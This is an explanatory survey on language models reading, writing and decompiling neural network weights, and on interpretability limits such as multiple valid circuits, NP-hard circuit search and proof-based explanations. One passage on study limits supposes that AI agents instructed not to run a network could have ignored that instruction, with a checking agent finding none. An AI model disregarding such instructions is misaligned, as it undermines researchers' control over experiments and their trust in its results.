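Writing weights works much less well when no short program exists for the task. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without giving it any images. Its three networks identified 49.6% of digits correctly on average. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit reached 82.0%, and a trained network of the same shape reached 96.7%.

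### Trained networks for three new games

Takehi and colleagues had also shown Astra the 17,253 weights of a policy produced by ordinary reinforcement learning and asked which game the policy played. Astra correctly named all four games (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway). In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, but both did no better than chance when Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights.

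People can do this too, according to Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. The prompt labels each input channel, for example as "agent" or "moving objects". For each channel $c$ and square $(x, y)$, Goedecke combined the 32 weights that leave that input into a single number,

$$\text{heat}_c(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} w_{c,x,y,j}^2},$$

and drew the results as a heatmap. In the agent channel, Breakout's paddle appears as a bright row at the bottom. The reason is that training never changes the weights from a square where a kind of object never appears, so they keep their small starting values.

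To find out whether Astra reads anything beyond this layout, Goworek and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three games that were not in the original experiment. They asked Astra about each policy three times:

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed | Name it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole: walk to moles in nine holes and hit them with the "do nothing" action | the nine holes, some of them dangerous | which action hits a mole | Whac-A-Mole (3 of 3) |
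| Asteroid: fall onto a spaceship while dodging its bullets | a moving target on the bottom row, moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | that the ship fires the hazards | Frogger (3 of 3) |
| Shooter: stay on the middle row and fire with "up" and "down" | the layout of the board | that a missed shot comes back from the other side; in two runs, that "up" and "down" fire | similar to Asterix (2 of 3), shooting gallery (1 of 3) |

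Astra read the layout rather than just guessing it. An earlier Whac-A-Mole policy, trained for much less time, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it assumed that the agent collects a mole by stepping on it. It also mistook "do nothing" for an action the policy avoids, because that output has the lowest constant term.

Some of these mistakes are more serious than others. The Whac-A-Mole policy has to choose "do nothing" when it stands on a mole, so its weights must contain that rule, and Astra failed to find it. The asteroid policy only needs to dodge bullets, so its weights may hold no information about who fires them. In that case, nobody could extract that information from the network.

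Other experiments suggest that language models rely on familiar layouts even when there is no picture. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained Atari policies that read the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial arrangement. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, probably helped by published lists of what each byte stores. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the same model on image classifiers. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, four of them vehicles, and Ahmed moved the vehicles to different outputs. Claude still grouped those four outputs together, but it named them according to the usual class order and got every name wrong.

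### Different tasks for written and trained networks

The Breakout result and the results for the three new games come from different tasks, so they don't show how much harder trained weights are to read. For Breakout, the agents knew the rules, had the source code, could calculate in Python and had to produce a program. For the new games, Astra had no tools and no rules, and had to say what the game was. The lack of tools or the lack of rules could explain part of the gap. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports Liu and Yang's finding that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The policies for the new games are about five times larger than the 3,457-weight networks.

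Goworek and colleagues don't report decompiling any network trained by reinforcement learning, and nobody else seems to have published an attempt with this method. The experiment would be easy to set up because Takehi and colleagues released the trained Breakout policy from their reading test. The same agents could receive its weights, the rules and the source code, and researchers could then count how often the resulting program chooses the same move as the policy. Huang and colleagues recovered short programs from trained transformers, but they did so by running the networks many times and simplifying them through further training.

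*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) offers the nearest comparison with the same language model, Astra. It tested Astra on many kinds of weight-editing task at increasing difficulty. Astra's success rate stayed at 100% for constructed weights but fell for trained ones. Language models can read the full behaviour of very small networks. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), a language model listed a network's actions after 15 possible histories of an opponent's moves, and 34 of its 36 lists were exactly right. A Breakout policy has to respond to far more than 15 situations.

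### Criticisms and limits of the experiments

In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) argues that models can turn a hand-designed algorithm into weights, but that this is not evidence that they understand weights produced by training. The decompilation supports this distinction, since the network the agents read was a hand-designed algorithm turned into weights. Maier also criticises the MIT experiment for using only one network per game and for omitting the obvious comparison, the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues' Python programs supply that comparison, and they did better than the network.

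The PPO networks were a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which a tuned version of PPO scored 679.3 on MinAtar Breakout, well above Astra's 517.4, although the two set-ups may differ. Astra's score therefore doesn't show that writing weights works better than training them. This doesn't affect the decompilation, which compares the programs only with the written network.

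Small numbers of runs can also mislead. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reported that a small open model correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in one attempt each. When Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times per game, it was right in 50 of 132 attempts.

Goworek and colleagues did their study in three days, and most of its results rest on one to five runs. Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote most of the code for the experiments, and nobody has independently reviewed it. The agents were instructed not to run the Breakout network, but they could have ignored the instruction. The researchers had another agent check for violations, and it found none.

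## Why agreement does not show which algorithm a network runs

The two Breakout programs chose the same move as the network in more than 49,000 game states. Such agreement is enough for someone who wants to replace a network with code, but it does not show that the code and the network work the same way, because different procedures can give identical outputs. This matters when predicting how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. For example, the reachability network of He and colleagues was right on every test node but based its answers on distances, so longer edges could cause errors.

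### Two circuits for "exactly one"

The exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs $x$ and $y$, written $x \oplus y$, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One circuit for XOR computes $p$ = "$x$ or $y$" and $q$ = "$x$ and $y$", then returns "$p$ and not $q$". Another computes $r$ = "$x$ and not $y$" and $s$ = "$y$ and not $x$", then returns "$r$ or $s$".

| $x$, $y$ | $p$, $q$ | $r$, $s$ | Output of both circuits |
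|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network has two hidden units that hold either $p$ and $q$ or $r$ and $s$. An interchange intervention can show which pair they hold. We run the network on (0, 1) but replace the first unit's value with its value from a run on (0, 0). If the unit holds $p$, its value drops from 1 to 0 and the output becomes 0. If it holds $r$, its value was already 0 and the output stays 1. Copying the value from a run on (1, 0) instead would not distinguish the two pairs, because the output would be 1 in both cases.

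No swap can distinguish the first circuit from one that stores $n$ = "neither $x$ nor $y$" in place of $p$ and returns "not $n$ and not $q$". Since $n$ is always the opposite of $p$, both accounts predict the same result for every swap. Whether the circuits are two algorithms or one algorithm with different labels depends on the definition of an algorithm.

A network could also contain both of the original circuits and return 1 if either of them does. Each circuit would be enough to produce the behaviour, so switching off only one would not change the output. There would be no single answer to which circuit the network runs.

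Real networks usually accept numbers other than 0 and 1, and there the choice of procedure can affect the output. Let $\sigma$ replace negative numbers with zero, and compare

$$f(x,y) = \sigma(x-y) + \sigma(y-x), \qquad g(x,y) = \sigma(x+y) - 2\,\sigma(x+y-1).$$

The formulas $f$ and $g$ both compute XOR correctly on all four pairs of bits. But when $x$ and $y$ are both 0.5, $f$ returns 0 and $g$ returns 1. Either formula works if the inputs are always bits, but to predict a network's output when both inputs are 0.5, we have to find out which formula it computes.

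### How many explanations fit a small network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network with six parts:

$$v_1 = y, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x \oplus y, \quad v_6 = y \oplus y = 0.$$

The network combines all six parts with XOR. Equal values cancel, so it returns $y$. Of the 64 ways to keep some parts and set the others to zero, 16 still return $y$ for every input. Five of these 16 contain no smaller selection that also returns $y$. One is $v_1$ alone, which reads $y$ directly. The other four pair a copy of $x$ with a copy of $x \oplus y$, so that $x$ cancels. This small network therefore has two different explanations that reproduce its output perfectly.

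Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that the usual tests did not single out one explanation. When they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, the circuit could have several interpretations. When they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for a part of the network that matched it, the algorithm could match several circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that exhaustive searches of toy models found many incompatible explanations, including for networks with random weights.

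The title of that paper refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, some brain regions appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper includes a similar demonstration with a randomly weighted version of the language model BERT. A probe trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted to some extent whether a sentence was positive or negative. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result.

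*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that researchers make when they look for circuits, and concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to reasonable changes in the analysis. It also cites earlier work in which faithfulness scores depended heavily on seemingly minor details of how researchers ablated the network.

Some of this variety is superficial, though. Huang and colleagues' ten transformers for finding the most frequent letter had seven different circuits among them, but only one program. Different circuits are a serious problem only if they carry out different procedures.

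### Whether one explanation is necessary

One response is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports this pragmatic view over the search for the one true algorithm. On this view, an explanation is a simplified model that answers a chosen set of questions about a network. Researchers should state the questions, the forms an explanation may take and how they measure its errors.

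For XOR, both circuits explain the outputs for bits equally well, but at most one correctly predicts what happens when hidden values are swapped. In the six-part network, removing any one of the first five parts changes the output, because that part's value no longer cancels or no longer reaches the output. The explanation based on $v_1$ wrongly predicts that removing $v_2$ is harmless, and the explanation based on $v_2$ and $v_4$ wrongly predicts that removing $v_1$ is harmless.

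*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) offers another response, a set of criteria for choosing among several valid explanations. One test it discusses is whether an explanation leads to a short proof about the network.

The pragmatic view works well for re-implementation, where it is easy to list the questions, namely whether the code gives the same output on the inputs that will occur. It helps less with unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can list them all in advance. Two explanations may agree on every question so far and still disagree on the next one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when several mechanisms in a network can each produce the same behaviour, and tighter limits on the permitted explanations when too many fit the data.

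### Comparing two networks without stating their algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an algorithm, without first working out what that algorithm is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

To apply this, they create variants of each network by changing parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then measure how well a linear formula can convert one network's internal activations into another's. In each comparison, they check whether a network is closer to a variant of itself than to the other network. If $f$ is the share of comparisons in which its own variant is closer, the score is

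$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2f - 1|.$$

If the two networks use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and turned each program into 100 different transformers. Every transformer was right at least 96% of the time, so outputs alone would reveal little about which program it used. But congruity was high between transformers with the same program, while it averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

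They also compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This pattern had unexplained exceptions, such as a higher score between one small Pythia model and the medium-sized GPT-2.

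If a small network and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to both. They could also use the test to check a re-implementation, by compiling an extracted program into a transformer and comparing it with the original network. But creating the variants requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier circuit studies, so mistakes in those studies could affect the scores.

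### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works, because it is easier to read and leaves fewer candidates. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards, which the six-part network can illustrate:

| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one part is essential | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
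| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks the circuit | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Smallest | no working circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

A program that removes the six parts one at a time, as long as the output stays right, stops after removing $v_6$. Removing any one of the remaining parts then breaks the circuit, although removing $v_2$, $v_3$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ together leaves $v_1$, which works. Trying every combination avoids this problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional part. A network with 31 units has about 2 billion possible circuits, and one with 72 has about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

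Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one particular input. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but a fast method that finds one whenever one exists would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other hard problems, including whether a map has a tour shorter than a given length. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

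The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Even checking a proposed circuit may then take far too long, since 100 yes-or-no inputs have $2^{100}$ combinations. The problem remains hard even if the network has few layers or the circuit only needs to be close to the smallest possible size.

Quasi-minimal circuits are much easier to find for a single input. A program puts the units in order, removes the first half and checks whether the output is still right. If it is, the program removes more units, and otherwise it puts some back. It halves the range each time until it finds a unit whose removal breaks the circuit. This takes about ten checks for 1,000 units, but the circuit may still contain many units it doesn't need.

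These results concern the worst case, the hardest networks anyone could construct, so they do not show that a particular trained network is hard to analyse. He and colleagues found the ten Bellman–Ford connections quickly, helped by a penalty that had pushed most other weights close to zero. Programs for other NP-complete problems often solve large practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest converting some circuit searches into a form those programs accept. Methods that give up the guarantee are also useful. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents a method that needs an amount of computation only polynomial in the size of the network.

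The worst case should not be dismissed either. Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack a structure that would make the search easy, though they note that such a structure might exist. Fast methods often produce circuits that contain unnecessary parts or fail outside the inputs used to find them. Someone who just needs working code can tolerate unnecessary parts, but a circuit that fails on other inputs is useless for predicting what the network will do there.

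### Accounts that lead to proofs

Testing a network on sample inputs cannot guarantee how it behaves on the rest, but a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how a network works to prove a minimum for its accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

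In their account, the attention head first attends more to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 60 and 59 and the others are much smaller, 60 gets about 77% of the attention and 59 gets about 23%.

Running a transformer on all 16.8 million possible inputs would also prove its exact accuracy, without any understanding of how it works. An account makes the proof shorter because researchers can check the attention and the copying separately instead of trying every combination of numbers. For anything the account leaves out, the proof assumes the most harmful possible effect. These are averages over the 151 transformers:

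| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the account | 2 million | 70.2% |

A wrong account can weaken the guarantee here but cannot make it false. Some of the short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. The guarantee's strength is therefore a useful measure of how much an account captures. However, it concerns the network's accuracy and does not rule out another account that would do as well.

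Proofs for larger networks are difficult mainly because small unexplained effects accumulate. In practice these effects may mostly cancel out, but a proof must cover the worst case, in which they all add up. With enough components, the guaranteed accuracy can fall to a useless level even if the network is almost always right.

Hadad and colleagues apply proofs to circuits in image networks. They connect the full network and a proposed circuit to the same input, then use a verification program to determine whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a set tolerance. The proof covers three images and every version of them in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. They compared circuits found this way with circuits that they had checked only on the three images themselves:

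| Network's task | Parts in network | Parts in circuit, images only | Share that pass the proof | Parts in circuit, proved | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Photographs in ten classes | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

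Most circuits that matched the network on the original images failed to match it on some slightly altered version of those images. Adding a few parts fixed this. But when Hadad and colleagues allowed pixel changes five times as large for the digits, the circuits proved to match the network grew to 28.8 of its 31 neurons. Circuits that large explain very little because they are nearly the whole network.

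These networks are all small. The digit network has 10,479 weights, while the router alone in Duan and colleagues' copy of POMO has about 845,000. The guarantees also cover only inputs close to a few images, not unfamiliar inputs in general. Hara and Watanabe's proofs for relational networks cover graphs of every size, but they required the correct formula in advance.

### Benchmarks with known circuits

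Researchers can also test extraction tools on networks built to have known circuits. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, contains transformers trained to keep the circuit of a compiled RASP program. When Tan and colleagues tried this training on 30 programs from another collection, TracrBench, only eight of the resulting transformers passed their checks.

Tan and colleagues used such transformers to train a graph network that predicts which connections belong to a circuit. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random circuit connection above a random one outside the circuit. Its median score on 16 new cases was 0.946, while a method adapted from one used to explain graph networks scored 0.950.

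Benchmarks like this can show which connections a tool misses or wrongly includes. Because the original program is known, they could also test whether a person or a tool can recover the algorithm from the circuit. They provide weaker evidence about networks trained in the usual way, which are not constrained to use one circuit and may contain several overlapping ones.

A high score can also leave a programmer with many false leads to check. With a score of 0.946, about 5% of the connections outside the circuit rank above a typical circuit connection. If a transformer had 1,000 connections outside the circuit, about 54 would be false leads, more than five times the number of connections in the Bellman–Ford circuit.
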